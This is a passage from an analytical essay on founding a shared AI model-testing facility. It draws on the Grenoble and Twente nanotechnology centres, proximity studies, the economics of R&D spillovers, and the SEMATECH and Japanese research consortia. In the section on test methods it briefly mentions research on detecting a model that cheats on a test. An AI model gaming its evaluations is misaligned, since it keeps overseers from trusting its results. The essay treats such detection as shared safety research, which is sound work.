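The most serious limit of these cases as a guide for AI is the shortage of large competitors. Robinson and colleagues found that none of the bigger firms in the three Dutch regions was active in nanotechnology at the time. The closest to direct rivals were three small spin-offs, LioniX, MicronIt and CapiliX, which all made chips that handle tiny amounts of fluid. They drew on the same university's skills, and Robinson and colleagues do not discuss how they kept their designs from one another. Large chipmakers did work together near Grenoble, but in a separate production alliance at Crolles. The two cases can therefore suggest how to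 found a shared facility, but they provide very little evidence about whether fierce competitors would use it.

### What the two centres became

Reinhoudt, who had campaigned for a new NanoLab building in Twente, handed MESA+ to Dave Blank in January 2007, the month construction began. The new laboratory opened in 2010 with a cleanroom of 1,250 square metres, and the old building became a shared production site for small companies. In its first five years, the new laboratory supported at least 120,000 hours of research and more than 2,000 publications. The University of Twente's *General purpose MESA+ clean room facilities* reports 28,000 hours of use a year by 400 academic and industrial users, about 80 of them new each year.

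Companies still grow out of MESA+. In 2024, LioniX, one of the spin-offs in the 2007 study, and two other firms signed a new agreement for all companies that use the cleanroom. The University of Twente's *MESA+ Meeting* includes a presentation by Sabratha, a spin-off founded in November 2025. Sabratha makes photonic chips, which process signals with light, and does part of this work in the NanoLab. In October 2026, IO+'s *Enschede chip factory clears major construction hurdles* reported that New Origin was ready to build a photonic chip factory in Enschede, where MESA+ is based.

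Robinson and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this growth, although public money still pays for much of it. In 2024 the European Union and eleven countries committed €380 million to a pilot plant for photonic chips, with a significant share for Twente.

The national network has grown too. NanoLab, now NanoLabNL, had four locations when Dirne (2013) chaired its steering board. A December 2025 plan by Quantum Delta NL (2025), the Dutch quantum technology programme, lists five and proposes to renew the equipment at all of them. Philips, the only large company in the scheme, had a seat on the first board but became the least attached member. The University of Groningen's *Zernike NanoLab Groningen* later listed it only as an associate partner.

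By 2010 Minatec had 4,000 people, divided about equally among students, academic researchers, applied researchers and industry staff. They produced about 300 patents a year. Guibert put total investment over the previous decade at more than €1.5 billion, ten times what Therme had first raised. But Minatec adds up all its partners' budgets, which Guibert says it does to raise its international profile, so the total must include some work that would have gone ahead without Minatec. By 2010 the CEA was also extending the model to energy and biology in a larger project, GIANT, which it expected to complete by 2020.

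### Who could found an AI facility

Therme and Reinhoudt each ran the laboratory central to his plan. By analogy, the most likely founder of a shared AI testing facility is the head of an organisation that already tests models.

AISI has the most to build on, with its staff, its tests and its foreign contacts through the international network of institutes. Therme and Reinhoudt used similar contacts to win support at home. But developers can refuse to give AISI their newest models. CAISI can draw on classified expertise, but it has no permanent director who could spend three years persuading people. METR has already examined four rival developers in one exercise, but it would need far more secure infrastructure to hold their models itself.

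The founder could also be an organisation with no laboratory of its own. Guibert notes that most innovation campuses have one main operator behind them, such as Singapore's Economic Development Board or Philips in Eindhoven. A government development agency could do the same for AI testing. A leading AI developer would be a poor choice because it would not be neutral if it controlled the facility that tested its competitors.

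The founder would influence what the facility tested, just as existing skills and machines shaped what Grenoble and Twente worked on. A facility that grew out of AISI would probably be strongest in cyber security, and one that grew out of METR in the behaviour of AI agents inside companies. A founder who wanted broader coverage would have to fund it early, before the first staff and tests shaped the facility's focus.

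Public funders might also insist on wider membership in an AI facility, as they did in the Netherlands, where adding four universities to NanoNed made it harder to coordinate. Adding more governments or companies to an AI facility would also put more people close to unreleased models and secret tests.

Promising a facility before it is built may work less well for AI testing than it did in Grenoble. Therme asked his partners for money and cooperation, and they could judge his plan by LETI's record. The founder of an AI testing facility would also have to ask developers for their most valuable models, and could not show them in a presentation that an unbuilt facility would keep those models safe. It might be wiser to start as Grenoble did in the 1980s, with a modest shared laboratory and a few partners. The laboratory could begin with models already on the market, and ask for unreleased ones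 after developers had seen how it handled those.

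## Whether a shared facility needs a single site

Minatec and NanoLab both shared equipment under common rules, but only Minatec tried to bring most of it into one building. The word "platform" covers both cases, which blurs the difference between co-location (keeping equipment and people in one place) and coordination (running them under common rules). *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of collaboration in AI research, similarly distinguishes physical closeness from other kinds, such as organisational and social ties. The difference matters for AI testing because rival developers might accept common rules long before they would accept sharing a building.

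### Coordination without a single site

Robinson and colleagues describe the Dutch platforms as "not co-located but coordinated across a few locations". Each centre kept its own laboratory, and NanoLab's board set the common rules.

NanoLab and Minatec differ in degree. NanoLab was a network, but each Dutch centre kept its equipment in one place. Minatec helped its users reach platforms elsewhere in Grenoble, and its researchers could use a neutron source and a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays) less than half a mile away. Guibert's account of Saclay also suggests that a single site can have very little coordination.

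Two cases cannot settle whether one site works better than several. Both had coordination, so they show that it is possible with either arrangement, but not what a single site adds. The settings also differed. Grenoble was strong in physics and had large chipmakers nearby, while the Dutch centres leaned more towards biotechnology and had few large firms around them. The founders did not choose freely between the two designs either, because Therme was pooling machines that were mostly in one neighbourhood already, and Reinhoudt needed the support of centres in three cities. If Minatec had later outperformed NanoLab, any of these differences might have been the reason.

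### What closeness changes

Merz and Biniok (2010), in *How Technological Platforms Reconfigure Science-Industry Relations*, compared three Swiss platforms for micro- and nanotechnology and found that they created new contact between universities and companies, but not necessarily new research collaboration. The platforms treated academic and industrial users differently, and Merz and Biniok suggest that this form of openness to industry may even help public science stay independent. The finding is mildly encouraging for AI testing because it suggests that organisations can use the same facility as separate customers, although the users in this study were universities and companies rather than companies competing with one another.

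The effect of closeness is hard to measure because laboratories usually have some say in where they go, and those that often write papers together may have become neighbours for that reason. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies the Jussieu campus in Paris, where laboratories had little say. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risk, and Jussieu was full of it. From 1997, a separate public body moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice. In the study's data, which run to 2010, the moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs.

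Catalini compared each pair with itself before and after a move, using the equation

Y(i,j,t) = γ(i,j) + δ(t) + β × C(i,j,t) + ε(i,j,t)

Here Y is 1 if laboratories i and j published together in year t, and 0 otherwise. γ stands for whatever makes that pair more or less likely to collaborate in general, δ for anything that affected the whole campus that year, and ε for chance. C is 1 once a move has put the two laboratories in the same building, so β measures the effect of coming to share a building.

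The estimate of β was about 1.5 percentage points. This is small in absolute terms, but only 0.4% of pairs published together in a typical year, and Catalini describes the effect as making collaboration 3.5 times as likely. The increase began at least two years after a move. During the moves, the laboratories reduced their work with more distant parts of the campus by more than they increased it with their neighbours.

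Separating two laboratories had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. If closeness mainly made joint work easier to carry out, collaboration should have dropped when the partners moved apart. The effect of moving together was also clearest for pairs whose earlier papers had little in common, which probably knew least about each other. Catalini concludes that being close mainly helps scientists find new partners. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, similarly concludes from the study that closeness matters for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going.

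A brief meeting may be enough to start a collaboration. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room for 90 minutes to share information. Those who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. This evidence supports bringing AI testers together, at least for a time. A computer security specialist and a biologist who both test models may never meet otherwise, and could keep working together after going home. The evidence doesn't support bringing together the developers whose models they test.

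The Diamond Light Source, a £380 million British synchrotron, provides evidence on where to site a whole facility. The government first planned to build it at Daresbury, near Manchester, but chose Harwell, near Oxford, in 2000 after a public row. In *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, Helmers and Overman (2017) used Daresbury as a comparison, assuming that research around the two sites would otherwise have developed similarly. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, they report that scientists within 25 kilometres of Diamond produced about 11% more articles between 2000 and 2010 than they would have if it had been built elsewhere. Some of the extra articles did not use the synchrotron. Daresbury's older synchrotron closed in 2008, which could have widened the gap between the two sites.

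The growth came mainly from more scientists working near Diamond, and individual scientists did not become more productive. Most of the increase came from people new to the field, since few established scientists moved there. That could matter for AI testing, where skilled staff are the scarcest input, because a visible site might draw people into the work even if it did not make them more productive.

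A single site does not require its users to be there, either. In their 2013 working paper, Helmers and Overman explain that researchers can post their samples to Diamond, where staff run the experiments, although this leaves less room to change the plan along the way. An AI developer could likewise submit a model to a testing facility without sending employees there.

Companies may gain more knowledge through formal agreements than through being close to a research site. Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, in *From Public Labs to Private Firms*, traced how knowledge from publicly funded French research clusters reached companies. They found that it spread mainly through contracts between the two, and less through staff changing jobs or informal contacts.

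### When neighbours learn by watching

Some spillovers come from watching. When one firm tries a new method, people nearby see how it turns out and copy it or avoid the same mistake, so several firms in the region can benefit from one experiment. Duranton and Kerr list some ways this might make firms in larger cities more productive: they may hear more ideas, more varied ideas, or the latest ideas sooner.

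Copying can benefit a region while hurting the firm that had the idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new training method is worth 10 to an AI developer while nobody else has it, and 6 once a neighbour has copied it. The copy is worth 7 to the neighbour. The region gains 3, because the total value rises from 10 to 13, but the inventor loses 4. An official promoting the region would therefore want the two companies close together, while the inventor would want to keep the method secret unless it expected to learn as much from the neighbour as it gave away.

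In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) measured this kind of imitation among 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building. The start-ups took whichever office fell vacant when they reached the top of a waiting list, so they could not easily choose their neighbours. Roche and colleagues tracked which tools each company used to build and run its website, such as software for analysing visitors. A company was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool that another company already used if their offices were within 20 metres of each other. Beyond 20 metres, companies on the same floor were no more likely to adopt each other's tools than companies on different floors.

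Roche and colleagues got their data from BuiltWith, a service that anyone can use to see what a website runs on. A neighbour could add experience, such as whether a tool had raised sales or caused trouble. The effect was strongest where companies had many tools to choose from or were buying a type they had never used, which is where such advice would be most useful. Similarly, AI developers often know roughly what their rivals are attempting, and would learn more from hearing which attempts had failed.

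Roche and colleagues also come closest to testing what happens between rivals. For companies in different product markets, being close raised the chance of imitation by 3.7 percentage points. For companies in the same industry or with the same type of customer, the effect was 2.3 points smaller, a reduction of more than 60%, though some imitation remained. Similar companies may already have had other ways to learn the same things, as Roche and colleagues suggest, or they may have been more careful about what they said. The measure of similarity is only a rough guide to competition, since two firms that both sell to businesses may not compete with each other.

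This kind of learning doesn't depend on cooperation either. In Paris, laboratories that became neighbours gradually cited more of the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately. Catalini counted joint papers and shared references, Roche and colleagues counted copied web tools, and Helmers and Overman counted articles. None of them measured whether rival firms cooperate more when they are close, so their work gives better reason to expect leaks in a shared building than to expect cooperation.

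Giving rival developers separate wings and kitchens could reduce the leaks. In the co-working building, neighbours between 21 and 30 metres apart influenced each other only if the path between their offices crossed a common area, such as a kitchen. But separation would also remove the chance meetings that are the usual reason for putting people in one building, and testers who move between the wings could still carry information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several developers could pass on know-how without meaning to. This could happen just as easily if each developer were in a different city.

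### Which AI tests need a site

A physical site is useful when a test involves a model, questions, materials or people that cannot safely be moved.

**Tests through a remote interface.** In most outside evaluations, testers send a model prompts over the internet and read its answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access because testers see nothing of the model's internal workings. Two teams on different continents can test the same version on the same day. They need common rules on prompts, tools and computing budgets to make their results comparable, but sharing a building would add very little.

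An interface can also give testers a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, without handing over the model itself. An expert can use those probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. Limits on what testers may request and record would address that risk more directly than a single site would.

Tests of dangerous abilities are a partial exception, because a criminal who got hold of the testers' login could misuse a model whose safeguards were off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that working on site could be more secure than remote access when testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On site here means at the developer's premises, so the argument supports sending testers to each company.

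Some tests need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Testers with full, or white-box, access can examine the model's internal activity or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to give the most accurate risk assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as "currently highly limited", and developers decide who gets it.

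Model weights have to be stored on a guarded computer somewhere, so the physical site matters. But the developer already has such a computer, and every further copy gives a thief another target. A shared building with the weights of several leading models would be an exceptionally attractive target, so it would often be safer for the testers to travel. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that some developers may be more willing to grant deep access to evaluators who come to them, and Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including document rooms, escorts and background checks. If a single team visited each developer in turn and applied the same methods, the testing would be coordinated across several sites, much as NanoLab was. Some work could only be done at the developer. For instance, testers may have to attack a company's live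 security systems to find out whether it can protect its weights.

A serious drawback of visiting is that it puts secret questions within the developer's reach. The test has to bring the developer's weights and the testers' questions together, though each is safest with its owner. This could be done at a neutral site that both sides trust, or in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can process both sides' data without showing either side the other's. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably. Until then, a neutral site is most useful for tests that need both weights and secret questions.

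**Laboratory studies with hazardous biology.** To test whether a model can help a beginner grow a virus, researchers have to watch people work in a laboratory, some with the model's help and some without, because a written test can only show whether the model can correctly describe how to grow one. Dangerous organisms require a containment laboratory, but an ordinary teaching laboratory may be enough if a harmless substitute will do. Either way, people and materials have to be in a particular place.

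This kind of AI test is the most like work in a nanotechnology cleanroom, because both need costly rooms, trained staff and equipment that many users can share. The model's weights can stay with the developer, because participants can consult the model through an interface. Sharing one laboratory would also improve the evidence. Researchers could randomly assign participants to models from different companies and give everyone the same benches and instructions, so they would not mistake the effect of a better laboratory for that of a more dangerous model.

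CAISI's agreements allow for classified tests, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such a test might check whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct, when both the question and the right answer are state secrets. Officials cannot enter that question on a company's ordinary servers. They need approved rooms and computers, and the model usually has to be run there, so the developer must either trust the government with its weights or install them on a system that both sides control.

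Classified testing needs secure premises, but not necessarily one central building. Agencies that already have approved rooms could test there, using a common method. Secrecy also limits who can share a site, because foreign evaluators would generally need clearance from the host government. A classified site in the United States could therefore serve several American developers much more easily than it could serve an international network of testers.

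## Why rivals pay for a common facility

Governments and donors pay for most outside testing of AI models. In other industries, competing firms have sometimes paid for common facilities through a research consortium, an agreement to fund or carry out research together. Economists have a standard model of when this is in the firms' interest, and the best-known case to compare with it is SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers.

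### The spillover model

The model assumes that some of what one firm learns reaches its rivals. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's effective research is

X₁ = x₁ + βx₂

The spillover coefficient, β, ranges from 0, where firm 1 learns nothing from its rival's work, to 1, where it benefits as much as if it had done the work itself.

In the version in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), two firms first choose how much research to do, and this research lowers the cost of making each unit of their product. They then choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. The firms may cooperate on research but remain rivals in production.

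Suppose, with invented figures, that the price is $120 minus the number of units the two firms sell, and that each unit costs $60 to make before any research. Let x be the number of dollars that a firm's own research takes off its unit cost, and let that research cost x² dollars, so that each further saving is harder to find. If the firms decide separately, each chooses

x = 60(2 − β) / [9 − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

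If they set their research budgets together to maximise their joint profit, each chooses

x = 60(1 + β) / [9 − (1 + β)²]

In a joint venture that gives both firms all the results, β is 1. The table compares four arrangements, and β is 0.8 in those where the firms keep separate laboratories.

| Arrangement | β | Each firm's own research | Each firm's effective research | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
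| Separate research | 0.8 | 10.5 | 18.9 | $582 |
| Separate laboratories, coordinated budgets | 0.8 | 18.8 | 33.8 | $625 |
| Joint venture, voluntary contributions | 1 | 8.6 | 17.1 | $588 |
| Joint venture, binding contributions | 1 | 24.0 | 48.0 | $720 |

Two firms that set their research budgets separately do too little research because neither counts the benefit to the other. Coordinating the budgets corrects this, and a joint venture with binding contributions also gives each firm all of the other's results. Customers gain too, since the price falls from about $67 under separate research to $48.

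A joint venture with voluntary contributions produces the least research of the four, because firms free ride. Suppose both firms promise to contribute 24. If firm 2 quietly cuts its contribution to 10.5, its profit rises from $720 to $882, while firm 1's falls to $416. Firm 1 then has a reason to cut back too, and they end up contributing 8.6 each and earning $588 each, less than they would earn if neither could cut.

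Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report the same ranking from the wider theory, with binding joint ventures at the top and voluntary ones at the bottom. In this example, voluntary joint ventures come last only if β is above about 0.41. When spillovers are small, coordinated budgets can produce even less research. At a β of 0.2, firms would each choose 15.8 if they decided separately, but only 9.5 if they decided together. One firm's research then hurts its rival by taking sales more than it helps through spillovers, so firms that care about their joint profit do less of it. The harm and the benefit balance at a β of 0.5.

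### How competition cancels the gain

Rivals also have to consider what an advance is worth once both have it. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, found that industry-wide research agreements tend to benefit society when competition between the firms' products is weak, when spillovers would occur anyway, when sharing is technically easy, and when the agreement covers basic research rather than development.

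The example above shows how product competition reduces what firms gain from shared research. Without any research, each firm earns $400. A method that cuts one firm's unit cost by $9 raises its profit to $676 if the rival does not have the method, but only to $529 if both have it, because both then produce more and the price falls. If the firms sold identical products and undercut each other until the price equalled their costs, a shared advance would earn them nothing and customers would get all the benefit. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) explains that, in Katz's model, firms that foresee this will agree on less research than they would have done without a consortium.

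### SEMATECH

In the mid-1980s, American chipmakers were losing their market to Japanese ones. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that with the same equipment, Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American plants. In 1987, 14 US chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips. It had a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department.

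SEMATECH's rules limited free riding. According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each member had to contribute 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. They argue that without a minimum, firms would have paid almost nothing and relied on the others. To limit free riding by outsiders, SEMATECH also barred suppliers from selling machines developed with its help to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991.

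SEMATECH started slowly. Moore says that it spent heavily on production lines while its members disagreed about their purpose, some expecting the next generation of technology and others joint research on manufacturing. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that another obstacle was the chipmakers' reluctance to share the manufacturing processes on which their success in the market depended. This reluctance fits Katz's argument.

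The consortium therefore turned to the companies that supplied its members with machines and materials. Contracts with these suppliers grew from about 20% of its budget in 1988 to more than 60% in 1991. Every member could use a more reliable etching machine and still keep its own recipe for making chips. But LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced processes towards funding equipment companies.

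SEMATECH's members contributed staff as well as dues. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months, and a company could easily have sent people it did not miss. Moore says that the companies agreed for the first time to put good people into a partnership with government. Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) used interviews, observation and documents to study how this cooperation arose in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*. They found that after a disordered start, a "moral community" developed in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate and specific return. The spillover model does not include such norms. However, they developed among firms that were already paying compulsory dues, so the case does not show that norms could have replaced the dues.

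Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996, after the government and the members had each put in about $850 million. Ham and colleagues give its annual budget as $180 million in 1995 and 1996, half of it public, and $160 million in the next two years, all from members. The private contribution therefore rose from about $90 million to $160 million a year, although foreign firms that joined SEMATECH's international projects paid some of the increase. Flamm and Wang say the only certain conclusion about SEMATECH is that many of its members must have found it worth the money, since they kept paying without a subsidy.

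SEMATECH might still have needed public money to begin. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced the National Research Council panel, thought it was unlikely to have formed without the government, because government involvement made most companies feel they had to take part. This is one participant's opinion, but there is no reason in the history to doubt it.

Chipmakers spent little on a later shared project that had no subsidy from the beginning. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier move to larger silicon wafers, paying for much of the new equipment, and people at both companies told Ham and colleagues that the costs had outweighed the advantage of being first. No company wanted to lead the move to 300-millimetre wafers alone. In 1995, SEMATECH set up an international project to test the new machines, and 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan joined. Early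 plans allowed for up to $100 million a year, but the companies settled on $26 million for 18 months, or about $2 million each, and left the suppliers to pay for developing the machines. The small budget could reflect free riding or a sensible judgement of what the work was worth. When the chip market weakened in 1997 and the new wafers were delayed, the companies were glad to have spent little.

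### Whether SEMATECH saved money or added research

SEMATECH could have raised its members' own research spending by committing them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others. Alternatively, it could have lowered that spending by letting them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow call these the commitment and sharing hypotheses. They tested both with financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 firms, six of which had been SEMATECH members. They estimated how membership affected a firm's research spending as a share of sales, controlling for the previous year's share, the firm's age, lasting differences between firms, and industry-wide changes in each year.

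Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH membership lowered the share of sales that firms spent on research by about 1.4 percentage points. Members in the sample spent 10.6% of their sales on research in 1991, and by this estimate they would have spent about 12% without SEMATECH. The difference came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the whole sample's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH had mainly reduced duplication. In their view this weakened the case for a subsidy, because firms have every reason to pay for something that saves them money.

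They also asked all 14 current and former members directly. Only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

Flamm and Wang object to both the reasoning and the figures. A fall in spending does not prove that firms were sharing work, because in the spillover model coordinated firms also cut their research when β is low. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting their own products, and the total cost makes both products unprofitable. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, both may go ahead, and research spending rises. Flamm and Wang add that a subsidy can be justified even without spillovers, because an inventor rarely captures an invention's full value to its users.

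They also obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets. One coefficient published as −1.04 should have been about −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design semiconductors.

Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but did not get a clear answer. In one set of regressions, the long-run effect of membership ranged from a rise in research spending equal to 2.3% of sales to a fall equal to 8.7%, depending on which firms they included and how they weighted them. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, and that the result did not explain why. Lower spending would not be a failure, because if 14 firms each drop a $1 million project and get the same results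 from one shared $1 million project, the firms together spend $13 million less and learn just as much.

Flamm and Wang also describe a doctoral study by John Horrigan that bears on Katz's argument. It examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical advances. The announcements strongly benefited members that made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. This is the pattern to expect if competition passed the savings on to chip buyers. Companies outside SEMATECH also seemed to gain a little, which suggests that dues-paying members could not keep all the benefits to themselves.

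### Evidence from Japanese consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, but Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on almost every research consortium of companies that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, with enough information to use about 145 of them. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the consortium, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined.

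Taking part raised members' patents in the targeted fields only slightly, by about 5% in the comparison that best accounted for differences between firms.

To find out which consortia did best, Branstetter and Sakakibara used the similarity of members' patents to estimate the potential for spillovers. If one firm has 30 patents in optics and 10 in software, and another has 10 in optics and 30 in software, their similarity is 0.6, where 1 means the same mix of fields and 0 means no field in common. They measured product competition by how often members met in 591 narrowly defined product markets. Many firms belonged to several consortia, so they could compare the same firm's results across consortia with different members.

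Consortia of technologically similar firms did better, a result that held up in every version of the analysis. Consortia whose members competed in more products did worse in most versions, but the effect was not statistically significant in the strictest one. In a smaller sample with survey data, the estimated effect of product competition was positive, but again insignificant. Consortia in that sample did better when their members' research managers rated the research as more basic.

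This weaker result on competition gives little reason for optimism about AI testing. The Japanese government often chose firms that were not direct rivals, and on average a member competed with another member in only about 17% of its markets. So the study includes few groups of companies that compete as directly as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Larger budgets made little difference to the results. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, although they admit their measure of spending was imprecise. There were also signs that members were free riding by holding back ideas, even though their money was committed. Their lead over other firms shrank in the fourth to eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many of the consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research, so a member had a reason to wait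 until the consortium ended before patenting a useful idea.

### What the model predicts for AI testing

Judging from these studies, the clearest benefit of a shared evaluation facility would be ending duplicated work. If five developers each built an equivalent of AISI's Zero Energy range, the industry would pay for the same months of work five times.

Competition would also cancel less of this saving than of the saving from a shared advance in chipmaking. In the model, the price depends on the cost of making each additional unit. Building a test is a fixed cost, which doesn't change with the number of customers. If five developers split that cost, none has a new reason to lower its prices, so each can keep what it saves, at least until higher profits attract new competitors.

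The saving would be smaller if developers wanted different tests. If a developer used a shared facility in addition to its own testers, it would pay more for testing in total and get better results.

Some duplication is also useful as insurance. Ham and colleagues warn that when a whole industry plans together, every firm can make the same mistake. Suppliers that kept to the chipmakers' timetable for 300-millimetre wafers spent $25 million or more on each machine and ended up worse off than suppliers that ignored the timetable. If every AI developer relied on the same test for a dangerous ability and that test was faulty, they would all get the wrong result.

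Research on test methods resembles the basic research that suits consortia. Knowing how to detect a model that cheats on a test, or how large a computing budget to give it, helps every developer and doesn't make any one product more attractive. In a government survey that Irwin and Klenow cite, the chipmakers in SEMATECH named ways of evaluating equipment among its most useful research. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* treats SEMATECH's successor, International SEMATECH, as a leading example of a consortium built around measurement. But SEMATECH evaluated its suppliers' machines, so no member risked a bad result for its own product.

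Some AI tests are closer to product development than others. A set of programming tasks that measures a model's skill can also be used to train it, so a developer with an especially good set has a commercial reason to keep it private. Rivals should therefore be more willing to pay for common tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons than of how well it writes software.

AI developers have a further motive, which the spillover model leaves out, because an accident at one company could harm all of them. Ingram and Yue (2008) point out in *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation* that firms compete because they depend on the same resources, and that this shared dependence also gives them a reason to protect those resources together. AI developers all depend on public trust and on governments that let them release their models.

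Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious accident at any of five developers would cost each of them $1 billion in lost customers and new restrictions, and that $30 million of testing would lower the chance of such an accident by one percentage point. The testing would save each developer $10 million on average, so none would pay for it alone. If they split the bill, each would pay $6 million and come out ahead. But each would do better still if the other four paid, because it would get the same protection for free. This motive therefore makes the facility more valuable but doesn't solve the free-rider problem. It would also be weaker for a developer that expected to gain customers from a rival's accident.

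The model therefore predicts that rivals will pay for a common facility if it replaces work they would otherwise do themselves and if their contributions are binding. Members would need to fix their dues before testing begins, with a minimum payment and a notice period for leaving, as SEMATECH's members did. If contributions were voluntary, the budget would probably be small.

Public money could help to start the facility, as it probably did for SEMATECH, and members' dues could later pay for the tests that save members money. Tests that mainly protect other people would need public money for longer. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) explains that a firm does too little research when much of the benefit goes to others, and most of the people an AI accident might harm are not shareholders in any AI company.

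But public money can also discourage private contributions. A developer that can get a free test from CAISI or AISI has little reason to pay dues for the same test. A facility that depends on dues would have to offer something the government institutes do not, unless governments started charging for their tests.

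## Which firms join and which leave

The spillover model assumes two identical firms, so terms that suit one will suit the other. AI developers differ in how good their models are, how many testers they employ and how much they would lose if a rival learned their methods. A shared facility could attract some developers and put off others, possibly those whose models most need testing.

### Why the strongest firms may stay away

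In *Agglomeration economies, firm heterogeneity, and foreign direct investment in the United States*, Shaver and Flyer (2000) argue that a firm in a cluster helps its neighbours as well as benefiting from them, because they can copy its technology, hire its staff and use its suppliers. Firms with the best technology, staff and suppliers have little to learn from their neighbours and suffer when they catch up, while firms with the worst have a lot to learn and little worth copying. If firms act on this, the weaker ones move into the cluster and the stronger ones stay away. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy.

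Shaver and Flyer tested the argument on 101 factories that foreign companies built in the United States in 1987. The companies tended to choose states that already had a large share of their industry, but factories in those states were less likely to survive. Shaver and Flyer took a factory's large size relative to its industry as a sign of a strong owner, and owners of such factories had a weaker preference for those states. This fits adverse selection, but the measure of survival was crude. A factory counted as surviving only if the original investor still controlled it, so one sold at a good price counted as a failure.

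About 70% of the factories were Japanese, which may also have affected the result. *Location and survival of MNEs' subsidiaries* (Mariotti, Mosconi and Piscitello, 2019) cites research showing that Japanese manufacturers of the time often chose rural places, where they could hire people without factory experience and train them in their own methods. These firms may have avoided clusters for that reason rather than because they feared leaks.

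Mariotti and colleagues repeated the study with 90 foreign factories built in Italy between 2000 and 2002. At first they found no adverse selection. Factories in regions that specialised in their industry were, if anything, slightly more likely to survive, and large factories were not significantly less likely to locate there. Adverse selection appeared only in industries where Italian firms were strong exporters, such as furniture, leather and machine tools. Mariotti and colleagues conclude that a strong firm avoids neighbours that are able to use what they learn from it. Their result depends on the cutoff between strong and ordinary industries, and it weakened when they moved the cutoff very far.

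The best evidence comes from *Does Industry Agglomeration Attract Productive Firms?* (Belderbos, Fukao and colleagues, 2022), a study of 883 new factories in Japan. Each owner already had at least two plants in the same industry, so the researchers could measure its productivity before it chose a site, instead of judging its strength by its size. They also separated exporters from firms that sold only in Japan, which were more likely to compete directly with nearby plants.

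Among firms that sold only in Japan, the least productive were strongly attracted to places with many similar plants. In the published version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between places) in the local output of such plants raised the least productive firms' odds of choosing a place by 137% and lowered the most productive firms' odds by 11%. Exporters showed no such adverse selection, but they built only 136 of the factories.

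The 11% figure suggests that most strong firms were close to indifferent. In the 2022 version, Belderbos and colleagues found statistically clear avoidance only among roughly the top 1% of firms. The evidence that clusters attract weak firms is therefore much better than the evidence that they repel strong ones.

*Agglomeration and sorting in U.S. manufacturing* (Stella, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, supports one half of Shaver and Flyer's argument, that strong firms gain less from a cluster. It uses data from 1991 to 2019 on American plants in seven sectors that make food, textiles, clothing and shoes. Stella estimated how much more a plant produced when more people worked in the same sector within 10 kilometres. If the number of these workers rose by 10%, a highly productive plant (at the 75th percentile) would gain roughly 1 to 4 percentage points less output than a relatively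 unproductive one (at the 25th).

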